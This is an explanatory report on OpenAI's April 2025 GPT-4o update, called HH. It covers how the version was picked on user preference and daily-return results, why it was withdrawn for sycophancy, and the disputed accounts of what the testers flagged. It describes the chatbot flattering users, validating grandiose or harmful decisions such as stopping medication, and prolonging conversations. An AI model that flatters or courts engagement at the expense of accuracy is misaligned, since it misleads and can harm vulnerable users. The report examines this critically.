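# Reporting on OpenAI's use of return rates to choose ChatGPT versions

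## How does OpenAI update ChatGPT and test a new version?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. It writes its answers using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI changes this model often. In spring 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the withdrawn version, which staff called HH, had done best in tests with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely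 to return daily. Interpreting that report requires knowing how OpenAI makes and checks a new version, and what a measure of returning users counts.

The fault that led to the withdrawal is called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. OpenAI already had a written rule against it. In the April 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, the company wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one of the document's examples, a user wants an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The good reply praises the detail, suggests an improvement and mentions the missing pattern. The bad reply contains nothing false,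 but it only praises the poem, so the user learns nothing from it.

### How often the model changes

GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024 and remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI updated the model during those fifteen months but kept the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fullest public account of the process and reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. It is not clear which five. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain six dated entries for general GPT-4o updates up to that point: three between August and November 2024, then one each in January, March and April 2025.

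Some of these entries contained little detail. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that "experiment results and qualitative feedback" had shown that users tended to prefer the new version, but said it did not yet know how to describe in detail how the responses differed. In the note for 25 April 2025, it listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds.

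OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without new training by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It did so in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Between then and the end of May, it announced three changes to the tone or style of its Instant models.

Such changes can matter a good deal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users who may be losing touch with reality, tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface for software developers in August and October. It found roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones in August, but the ratio was reversed in October. Another language model graded the responses, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Even so, a finding about "GPT-4o" or "GPT-5" needs to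 include the date of the test.

### From base model to candidate

An update starts from a pre-trained base model, which can continue a text but does not behave like an assistant until it has been post-trained. OpenAI said in May 2025 that post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to many prompts. The training system rates the responses and adjusts the model to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

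The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for particular qualities. OpenAI's list of what it takes into account includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Each signal carries a weight. The company has not published the weights or the way it combines the signals, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

total score = (weight 1 × correctness) + (weight 2 × user approval) + …

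An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for user approval, while a blunter answer scores 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, the blunter answer has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody asked for it.

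Something like this seems to have happened with the April 2025 update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval is probably not the only source of the sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences, the models already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The study did not include GPT-4o, and curated preferences differ from ChatGPT users' clicks, so the result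 does not contradict OpenAI's account of what changed in April. But it suggests that the new signal may have strengthened a tendency that earlier training had already created.

A typical update contains many such changes. Engineers test minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch. Combining them can cause problems that the separate tests miss. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

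The finished model is a candidate for release, and an update can have many candidates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, using slightly different recipes, and only the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went on to trials with users.

### The checks before release in spring 2025

OpenAI described four kinds of review. One was offline evaluation, in which staff run the candidate version on fixed sets of tasks, without users, and score the results. The evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

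OpenAI also did hands-on testing, which it informally called "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well spent a lot of time talking to each candidate, looking for problems that automated tests or user trials might miss. The company acknowledged that this involved "judgment and taste".

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Staff also checked answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI tested for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used these tests more to follow overall progress than to stop a release. It also checked potentially frontier models, those near the limit of what AI can do, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These models also went through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make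 a model misbehave. No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy.

The last step was an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. Because the groups are random, a difference between large groups that is too big to be luck must come from the product. OpenAI ran its test with a small number of users once it believed, after safety checks, that a candidate might be an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that HH also had to pass a vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI lists the vibe check earlier. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI does not say that the steps always followed a fixed order.

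OpenAI named three measures for the A/B test: thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences when users see two answers side by side, and "usage patterns". It introduced them with "such as", so there may have been others. The post did not mention return rates. "Usage patterns" could include them, but it could equally mean the number of messages people send or the length of their sessions. The statement that returning users counted in HH's favour therefore relies on the Times's reporting. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company pays attention to whether people return, but this is a general statement and not about the April test.

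OpenAI has since changed this process. In the May post it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. By June 2026 it had also begun to replay past conversations with a candidate model before release, as it explained in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The candidate writes a new answer in place of the old model's, and OpenAI checks the new answers for undesirable behaviour. For the GPT-5 series of reasoning models, the typical estimate of how often such behaviour would appear was off by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot measure undesirable behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and it mostly covers one reply at a time, so it would not show whether a user comes back the next day.

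### What a return rate counts

A return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period:

return rate = users active in the first period who are active again in the next ÷ users active in the first period

The periods may be days, weeks or months. Two other common measures are easy to confuse with it. Daily active users are the number of different people who use a product on a given day, whether or not they were there the day before. Time spent is how long they stay. Imagine an A/B test with 2,000 people in each group and these invented results:

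| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Monday | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, active again on Tuesday | 600 | 650 |
| Active on Tuesday but not on Monday | 400 | 350 |
| Daily active users on Tuesday | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time spent on Tuesday | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Next-day return rate | 60% | 65% |

Version B has a higher return rate than version A and the same number of daily active users, but its users spend much less time on it. A company would release B if it judged by return rate, but keep A if it judged by time spent.

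Terms for return rates vary, even within one company. Statsig runs a platform for A/B tests that OpenAI used for its own products and agreed to buy in September 2025. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) credits the platform with "a central role" in how OpenAI ships products. Statsig's *User Accounting Metrics (DAU/WAU/etc.)* uses "daily user stickiness" for the share of one day's users who are active the next day, and its standard "retention rate" covers only new users. Statsig's *Retention Metrics*, which explains the measures that customers can set up for their experiments, applies "retention" to existing users too. A reporter who hears that retention rose should therefore ask which users the figure covers.

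Statsig's customers can also choose what counts as "active." By default, Statsig counts anyone for whom the software has logged an event, but a customer can narrow this to, for example, people who log in. A session that runs past midnight makes a person active on both days, so someone who never left can count as having returned.

In an experiment, Statsig calculates the return rate from each user's days of use, starting when the user first encounters the version under test. Each day of use adds one to the denominator, and also adds one to the numerator if the user is active again within the chosen window. Someone who opens the app on five days is counted five times, so frequent users weigh more heavily in the result. OpenAI has not published the settings it used in April 2025.

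### Training signals and selection measures

A reward signal changes the model slightly with each score during training, while a selection measure helps the company choose between finished versions without changing them. The same data can serve both purposes. Thumbs-up clicks were a reward signal in the April 2025 update and were also among the measures in the A/B test that followed. The Times reported return rates as a measure in the A/B test. Saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to bring people back is therefore a different and larger claim than saying it chose a version that people came back to.

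Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a documented case of a company using returns to help select versions. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a conversation and a reply and estimates whether the user will start a new session within six hours. The team runs each candidate on 4,832 fixed test cases, averages the scores and combines them with other information to decide which versions to put in a live A/B test. A company could mathematically use such a score as a reward, but Li and colleagues use theirs only to measure. The other information proved essential because the predicted-return score alone pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 later comparisons.

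Choosing between versions becomes more like training when it is repeated. In *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Paleka compares a long series of A/B tests to evolution: if only the updates that keep users survive, the product drifts towards whatever keeps users, helpful or not. It is Paleka's inference that the industry uses retention as the main measure in such tests. The essay also explains why the pressure is weak. A yes-or-no decision on one update carries one bit of information, and picking the best of eight candidates would carry three, which is still tiny compared with a training run that scores responses repeatedly. Choosing between finished models also cannot create a trait that none of them has. HH's flattery came from its training, but the user tests could help HH get chosen.

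## What did the Times report about the choice of the April 2025 version?

The New York Times published its investigation on 23 November 2025, nearly seven months after OpenAI withdrew HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Most of the article is about people who lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT, and only a few paragraphs cover the choice of HH. The reporters attribute some steps in that choice to a named person or a stated number of employees, but give no source for others.

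The Khaleej Times, a newspaper in Dubai, reprinted the article on 30 November. The reprint is nearly complete but omits at least one passage, so quotations from it are worth checking against the original.

### How OpenAI came to measure usage

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop moneymaking products, and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He had worked at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Turley told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch. That company tracked, among other things, how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month.

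"This was controversial at the time," Turley said. Until then, OpenAI's staff had mostly cared whether a demonstration, such as the image generator DALL-E, impressed people. Turley remembers colleagues asking why usage would matter.

OpenAI had some figures before that. In OpenAI's July 2025 podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*, Turley recalled wondering on ChatGPT's first day whether the dashboard was broken. So systematic tracking, rather than counting users, was probably what was new in 2023.

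Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name the measurement company, but they say that OpenAI has since bought it. Writers should leave it unnamed unless a source identifies it. Statsig is an obvious guess, because OpenAI agreed to buy the A/B testing firm in September 2025. But OpenAI described Statsig as a platform for running experiments, which is a different business from audience measurement, and did not say in its announcement when it had become a Statsig customer.

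The preferred measures have also changed over time. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interview from March, Turley said usage used to fall at weekends and in the summer, when people were away from work. By the time of the interview, the measure he valued most was whether people came back after three months, a much longer period than the one in the Times's claim about April 2025.

### What OpenAI knew by March 2025

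Before the April update, OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. They also ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that the chatbot caused these outcomes, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more.

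The researchers published these findings in March 2025. That month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. Altman passed the emails to a few senior colleagues. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar".

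Excerpts from Hill and Valentino-DeVries on the MIT Media Lab's website include a passage missing from the Khaleej Times, which describes what happened to one idea from the study. The safety researchers had considered encouraging people to take a break during marathon sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. According to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

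This suggests that people inside OpenAI disagreed before the April decision about how much weight to give evidence on heavy use. However, no employee in the article says that the study came up when the company chose HH.

### From many candidates to HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update to GPT-4o, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become "an important measuring stick". The reporters do not attribute this claim to anyone, though a reader may take it as Turley's because it comes straight after his remarks about 2023.

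The Times gives no source for its account of the candidates either. It reports that engineers were trying to improve the model's memory, its science and coding, and "fuzzier traits, like intuition". It does not say exactly how many versions they made, or how many reached the shortlist based on intelligence and safety scores. OpenAI's public explanation from May 2025 also includes evaluations and a small A/B test, but it does not mention several finalists competing with one another, so the Times is the only source for that part.

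HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were "more likely to come back to it daily". This central claim is narrower than many retellings suggest.

The Times reported that users preferred HH's answers, which OpenAI could have learned from thumbs-up clicks or from showing people two answers side by side. It also reported that users came back more, which reflects their behaviour rather than their opinions. A version could do well on one measure and badly on the other, but HH did well on both. The reporters don't say which counted for more.

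The result about returning also covers only daily use. The article mentions weekly return in its general sentence about the metric, but nobody in the article claims that HH improved weekly return. "Daily" could mean the share of users who were active again the next day, or the number of days on which people used ChatGPT during the test.

Calling HH the standout suggests that it beat the other finalists. But the employees may have meant that it beat the version already in use, which an A/B test of this kind would normally include. If they meant only the finalists, HH could have come first without improving on what ChatGPT's users already had.

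Finally, the Times gives no figures. There is no return rate for any version, no size for the difference, and no indication of how many people took part or for how long. This matters because a very small effect can be statistically solid in a large test. Suppose that each group contains 100,000 people and that about 60% of them return the next day. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, would be:

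√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

A gap of half a percentage point is more than twice that standard error, so it would probably be real. An employee could then truthfully say that users were more likely to come back, even though HH had brought back only one extra person in every 200. The four employees' description therefore fits a tiny effect as well as a large one. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

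After the A/B test, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did a vibe check, and its members felt that something was off. OpenAI released HH anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", which is their own wording, and they cite no source for it. They do not say who made the decision. Turley was overseeing the update, but that doesn't mean he personally overruled the team.

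In May 2025 OpenAI said that it had gone ahead with the launch because of "positive signals" from the users in the test. In both OpenAI's account and the Times's, good results with users outweighed the doubts of expert testers, but neither account singles out return rates as the deciding factor. According to four employees, users in the test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. HH might have won on preferences alone, so the reporting doesn't establish that OpenAI released it because people returned more often.

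### Release, complaints and withdrawal

The Times dates the release to Friday 25 April, though OpenAI had begun the rollout the day before. OpenAI's release notes described the new version as more proactive and better at steering conversations towards a useful result. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Altman seems to have known almost at once that the personality had a problem. On the Friday, a user on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By the next day he had also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people excessively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

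Over the weekend, users posted examples. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another invented a story about sacrificing three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and the chatbot reassured them about their priorities. Others were more worrying. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes another in which the chatbot appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for deciding to stop taking their medication.

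Such screenshots are a poor guide to what most people thought of HH, because users posted the most striking replies and some had set out to provoke them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast in July that a small fraction of power users had raised the problem and that not many ordinary users had noticed it. Chen had an interest in making the episode sound small. But if he is right, the complaints do not contradict the A/B test, since a new version can please the average user and infuriate a minority.

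The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, offered another explanation at the time. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then provoked a public outcry. Piper guessed that users prefer a flattering answer when they see it next to a plainer one, but get tired of flattery when every answer contains it. This would explain the preference for HH better than it would explain the higher return rate, because users who had tired of the flattery would presumably have come back less, if the test ran long enough for them to tire of it.

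By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared to replace the model. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said such instructions cannot simply switch off sycophancy once training has built it into a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

On Monday the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised "war room" at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Turley told the Times he remembered thinking they had to solve the problem quickly. The company began the full rollback that day, and it took around 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day. HH had been ChatGPT's default model for about four days.

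Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that when the teams examined how they had made HH, they found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public account named this as only one possible cause. Either account explains how HH became so flattering, but not why it beat the other finalists. The finalists came from only slightly different recipes, so some of the others may have been flattering too.

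Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that a series of updates in 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT and made it act like a friend and confidant. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not attribute these cases to HH, which was available too briefly to explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. They also give no figures for the increase in use, or for how much any single update contributed to it.

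### Which version did OpenAI restore?

According to the Times, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG. The company did not want to go back further, because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

GG had a similar fault, though. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this remark after the HH debacle, but The Star and Live Science both date it to that Sunday, before the rollback began. The two most recent updates were then HH and GG, so Altman was describing both the version OpenAI was about to remove and the one it was about to restore.

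Other evidence also suggests that the problem began before the latest update. The user whose complaint Altman accepted on 25 April wrote that the model had been like this "lately", an odd word for an update that was at most a day old. CTV News quoted a user who said that in late March ChatGPT's answers had gone from cold but informative to sounding like "a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". eWeek, a technology news site, wrote that the problem seemed to stem from the update of 27 March. These are only impressions, and Altman may have used "couple" loosely, but it is reasonable to conclude that the rollback reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy and did not eliminate it.

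OpenAI's statements don't rule this out. On 29 April OpenAI said that people were now using "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. However, a reader who saw only this statement would not have learned that the chief executive had also criticised the previous update.

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a different answer about which version came back. Its article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the replacement as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024, and does not give a source. OpenAI's release notes list two further general updates between that one and HH:

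| Date of update | What OpenAI announced | Part in the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better work with uploaded files | Restored, according to The Batch |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better image analysis, more emojis | None reported |
| 27 March 2025 | Better coding, science and instruction-following | Restored, according to the Times (GG) |
| 25 April 2025 | Better use of memory, more proactive conversation | Withdrawn (HH) |

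The evidence strongly supports the Times's account. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and in the release notes it wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing one update would bring back the 27 March version. Returning to the November version would have meant undoing three updates and losing the gains in coding and science that, according to the Times, OpenAI wanted to keep.

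The Batch's error, if it is one, may have come from how OpenAI names models in its API, the interface through which software developers use them. When the March version came out, developers could get it only under the general name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI said that a dated model with the same improvements would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking through the dated versions of GPT-4o for the one before April could therefore have picked the one from November 2024. OpenAI has not published an identifier that would fully settle which version it restored, so "a version from late March" is the best description for now.

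### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

GPT-4o outlasted HH by more than nine months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days of their protests, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, he also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it.

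In its retirement announcement of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said it had reprieved GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to a newer model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said it had since used this feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth. Turley had already declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. With the new options available and only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI would remove it on 13 February.

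Quiroz-Gutierrez converts that percentage to about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. But OpenAI did not say whether "users" meant people active on a given day or a larger group. If it meant everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week, about 900 million people by March 2026, the figure would be closer to 900,000. The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have liked to keep the model, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and the total may have included people on the free plan, who could not choose it.

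Those who chose it were often deeply attached to it. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. When Altman appeared on the live podcast TBPN a week before the removal, a host said thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own replacements through the API, where OpenAI had left GPT-4o available.

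OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that access ended on 3 April, and the model was then no longer available on any ChatGPT plan.

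## What did the Model Behavior team object to, and was sycophancy flagged?

The Model Behavior team, which had doubts about HH before its release, had spent years making ChatGPT friendlier. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it helped change the chatbot's voice from "a prudent robot" to a warm, empathetic friend. Its members were therefore unlikely to object to warmth itself, and they were well placed to notice when a version was too warm.

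Joanne Jang, who led the team, wrote in her essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how "alive" a model feels to users depends heavily on post-training decisions, such as which examples to reinforce and what tone to prefer. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be warm and helpful by default "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". Jang admitted that some results of post-training decisions are unintended. For example, ChatGPT apologised for mistakes more often than OpenAI intended.

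Jang also discussed the April update in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists, quotes her as saying that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. She was commenting on how the company trained HH, not on what her team advised before the release.

OpenAI reorganised the team in September 2025. In July 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* listed Jang among the senior people who had left the company that year. Any claim that the disagreement over HH led to either event would need evidence.

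### What seemed wrong with HH

The only source for the objection is a member of Model Behavior, who told the Times that the team had said HH "felt off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries add, without giving a source, that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms. This may be what the team said during the vibe check, or how someone described the problem months later, when everybody knew what was wrong with HH. It is safer to attribute "felt off" to the team and the details to the Times.

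The details describe two faults, excessive validation and prolonging conversations. Only the first is sycophancy, since a chatbot can disagree with someone and still end every reply with another question. Those questions might get people to send more messages in one sitting without raising the return rate, which only measures whether people come back. The Times did not report how long people's conversations with HH lasted.

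OpenAI may have regarded some of this eagerness as an improvement, since it advertised HH in its release notes as more proactive. Two people could have noticed the same habit and disagreed about whether it was a fault.

### Did anyone call it sycophancy?

Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Yet on 2 May 2025, a week after the release, OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The two accounts compare as follows:

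| | The Times, November 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had doubts | Model Behavior, according to one member | "Some expert testers" |
| How HH seemed to them | It "felt off" | It "felt" slightly off |
| What the problem was | Prolonging conversations and over-the-top validation (no source given) | Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style |
| Discussion of sycophancy | A Slack channel, according to three employees | Discussions "for a while" about the risk in GPT-4o, but no explicit flag in hands-on testing |

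Both accounts agree that experienced testers were uneasy before the launch. This is the best-supported part of the story, because OpenAI admitted it when doing so was embarrassing, and a member of the team later confirmed it.

The accounts appear to conflict over whether anyone named the problem. OpenAI denies only that sycophancy was explicitly flagged during hands-on testing, and it acknowledges in the same sentence that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Some of that discussion could have taken place in the Slack channel. A tester, meanwhile, might have reported that HH's language was over the top, which OpenAI could later have classed as a concern about tone.

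The timing could also explain the difference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel after the vibe check and before the release, but they don't say when the team created it. Their article doesn't always follow the order of events, as with Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates. The team could have opened the channel because of GG, the late-March version, which users were already complaining about. On 22 April, two days before OpenAI began releasing HH, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the March update had made ChatGPT too eager to please.

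If the channel was about GG, both accounts can be accurate. But then it would be odd that no tester explicitly asked whether the next version was worse. Perhaps they were comparing HH with a model that already flattered people, so they noticed a new style rather than a new fault.

If the team discussed HH in the channel before the release, OpenAI's statement could still be literally true, because a Slack discussion is not necessarily part of formal testing. But it would be misleading, since most readers would conclude that nobody had recognised the problem in time. The accounts would contradict each other only if someone had reported, as part of the hands-on testing, that HH was sycophantic. The Times does not quote anyone saying this happened.

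"Slightly off" is also milder than the absurd flattery that users complained about, so testers may have seen a less extreme version. Georgetown Law cites a post on X by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If OpenAI added or changed this system message, also called a system prompt, after the vibe check, the testers would not have seen its full effect. But McLaughlin doesn't say in the quoted remark when that happened, and OpenAI mostly blames training in its own explanation.

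The channel's creation date, any messages in it about HH, and the testers' written notes would probably settle the matter. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what OpenAI's internal messages showed about its knowledge of sycophancy before 25 April. The Times's report that the channel existed only partly answers that question.

### OpenAI's admission

In its May post, OpenAI said it had to choose between releasing a version that had done well in evaluations and the A/B test and holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the version because users in the test had responded well, a decision it called "the wrong call" in the post. The company wrote that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention.

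OpenAI also admitted that its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, though their results had generally looked good. Its A/B test lacked the right signals too. OpenAI was researching mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, and emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

Tests for sycophancy already existed in 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety and policy research at OpenAI, welcomed its frankness about the missing evaluations. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he said he hoped the company would now have evaluations for every goal in the Model Spec.

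The lack of a test put Model Behavior in a weak position, because its members had only a feeling to set against the other side's data. With a test, they could have had numbers of their own, such as a finding that HH agreed with users' false claims twice as often as GG.

### Did OpenAI overrule the team?

On the day OpenAI published its post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the company had let its evaluations and A/B tests "overrule" the vibe checks. This is a fair description of the evidence, because OpenAI acted on the favourable results despite unfavourable impressions from the vibe checks.

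Saying that OpenAI overruled the *team* is a stronger claim, because it suggests that Model Behavior recommended against the release or asked for a delay, and that someone with more authority refused. Neither the Times nor OpenAI reports such a request. OpenAI writes that "we" decided, without naming anyone, and the Times's account doesn't answer Georgetown Law's questions about who authorised the release and how. The team's head may have accepted the decision. Members may also have argued hard against it without anyone saying so publicly.

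The team may not have had the power to stop a release. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release only after the withdrawal. If the team's role was advisory, OpenAI could have gone ahead despite its objections without formally overruling it.

The evidence supports saying that OpenAI released HH despite doubts among its expert testers. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that OpenAI ignored experts who had "raised the alarm". But OpenAI says it considered the testers' doubts before deciding, and "raised the alarm" is too strong for a feeling that something was slightly off.

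### Measurements against impressions

OpenAI's decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Its testers were a small group of specialists, and what bothers someone who has spent months studying a chatbot's tone may not bother anyone else. People also tend to notice change and dislike it. An A/B test measures the responses of many more people, all ordinary users who don't know what the designers intended. The doubts about HH were also vague, and a company that held back every version that made somebody uneasy might never release anything.

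How much weight such unease deserves depends on how often it is right, and OpenAI has not published its testers' record. Suppose that 20 candidates have reached this stage and two had a serious fault. Suppose also that the testers felt uneasy about both of those and about six of the 18 sound ones. Two of the eight candidates that made them uneasy, or 25%, would then be faulty, compared with 10% of all candidates. If OpenAI had delayed all eight, three out of four delays would have held up a sound model.

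A good A/B result can change this estimate. The rule is:

odds of a fault after the test = odds before × (chance that a faulty version does well ÷ chance that a sound version does well)

Many faults, such as slow or confusing answers, usually make a version do badly with users. Suppose 20% of faulty versions do well, compared with 80% of sound ones. If a version had a 25% chance of being faulty before the test, doing well lowers that chance to about 8%, so releasing it looks reasonable.

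A good test result is not reassuring when the possible fault is flattery, because people often like being flattered. If a flattering version is as likely to do well as a sound one, the fraction in the calculation equals one and the chance of a fault stays at 25%. If it is more likely to do well, a good result should make the company slightly more worried. The A/B test could show that users liked HH, but not whether they liked it for a good reason.

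This is the most serious criticism of the decision. If vibe checks exist to catch what an A/B test might miss, it makes little sense to dismiss a warning from one because the A/B test went well.

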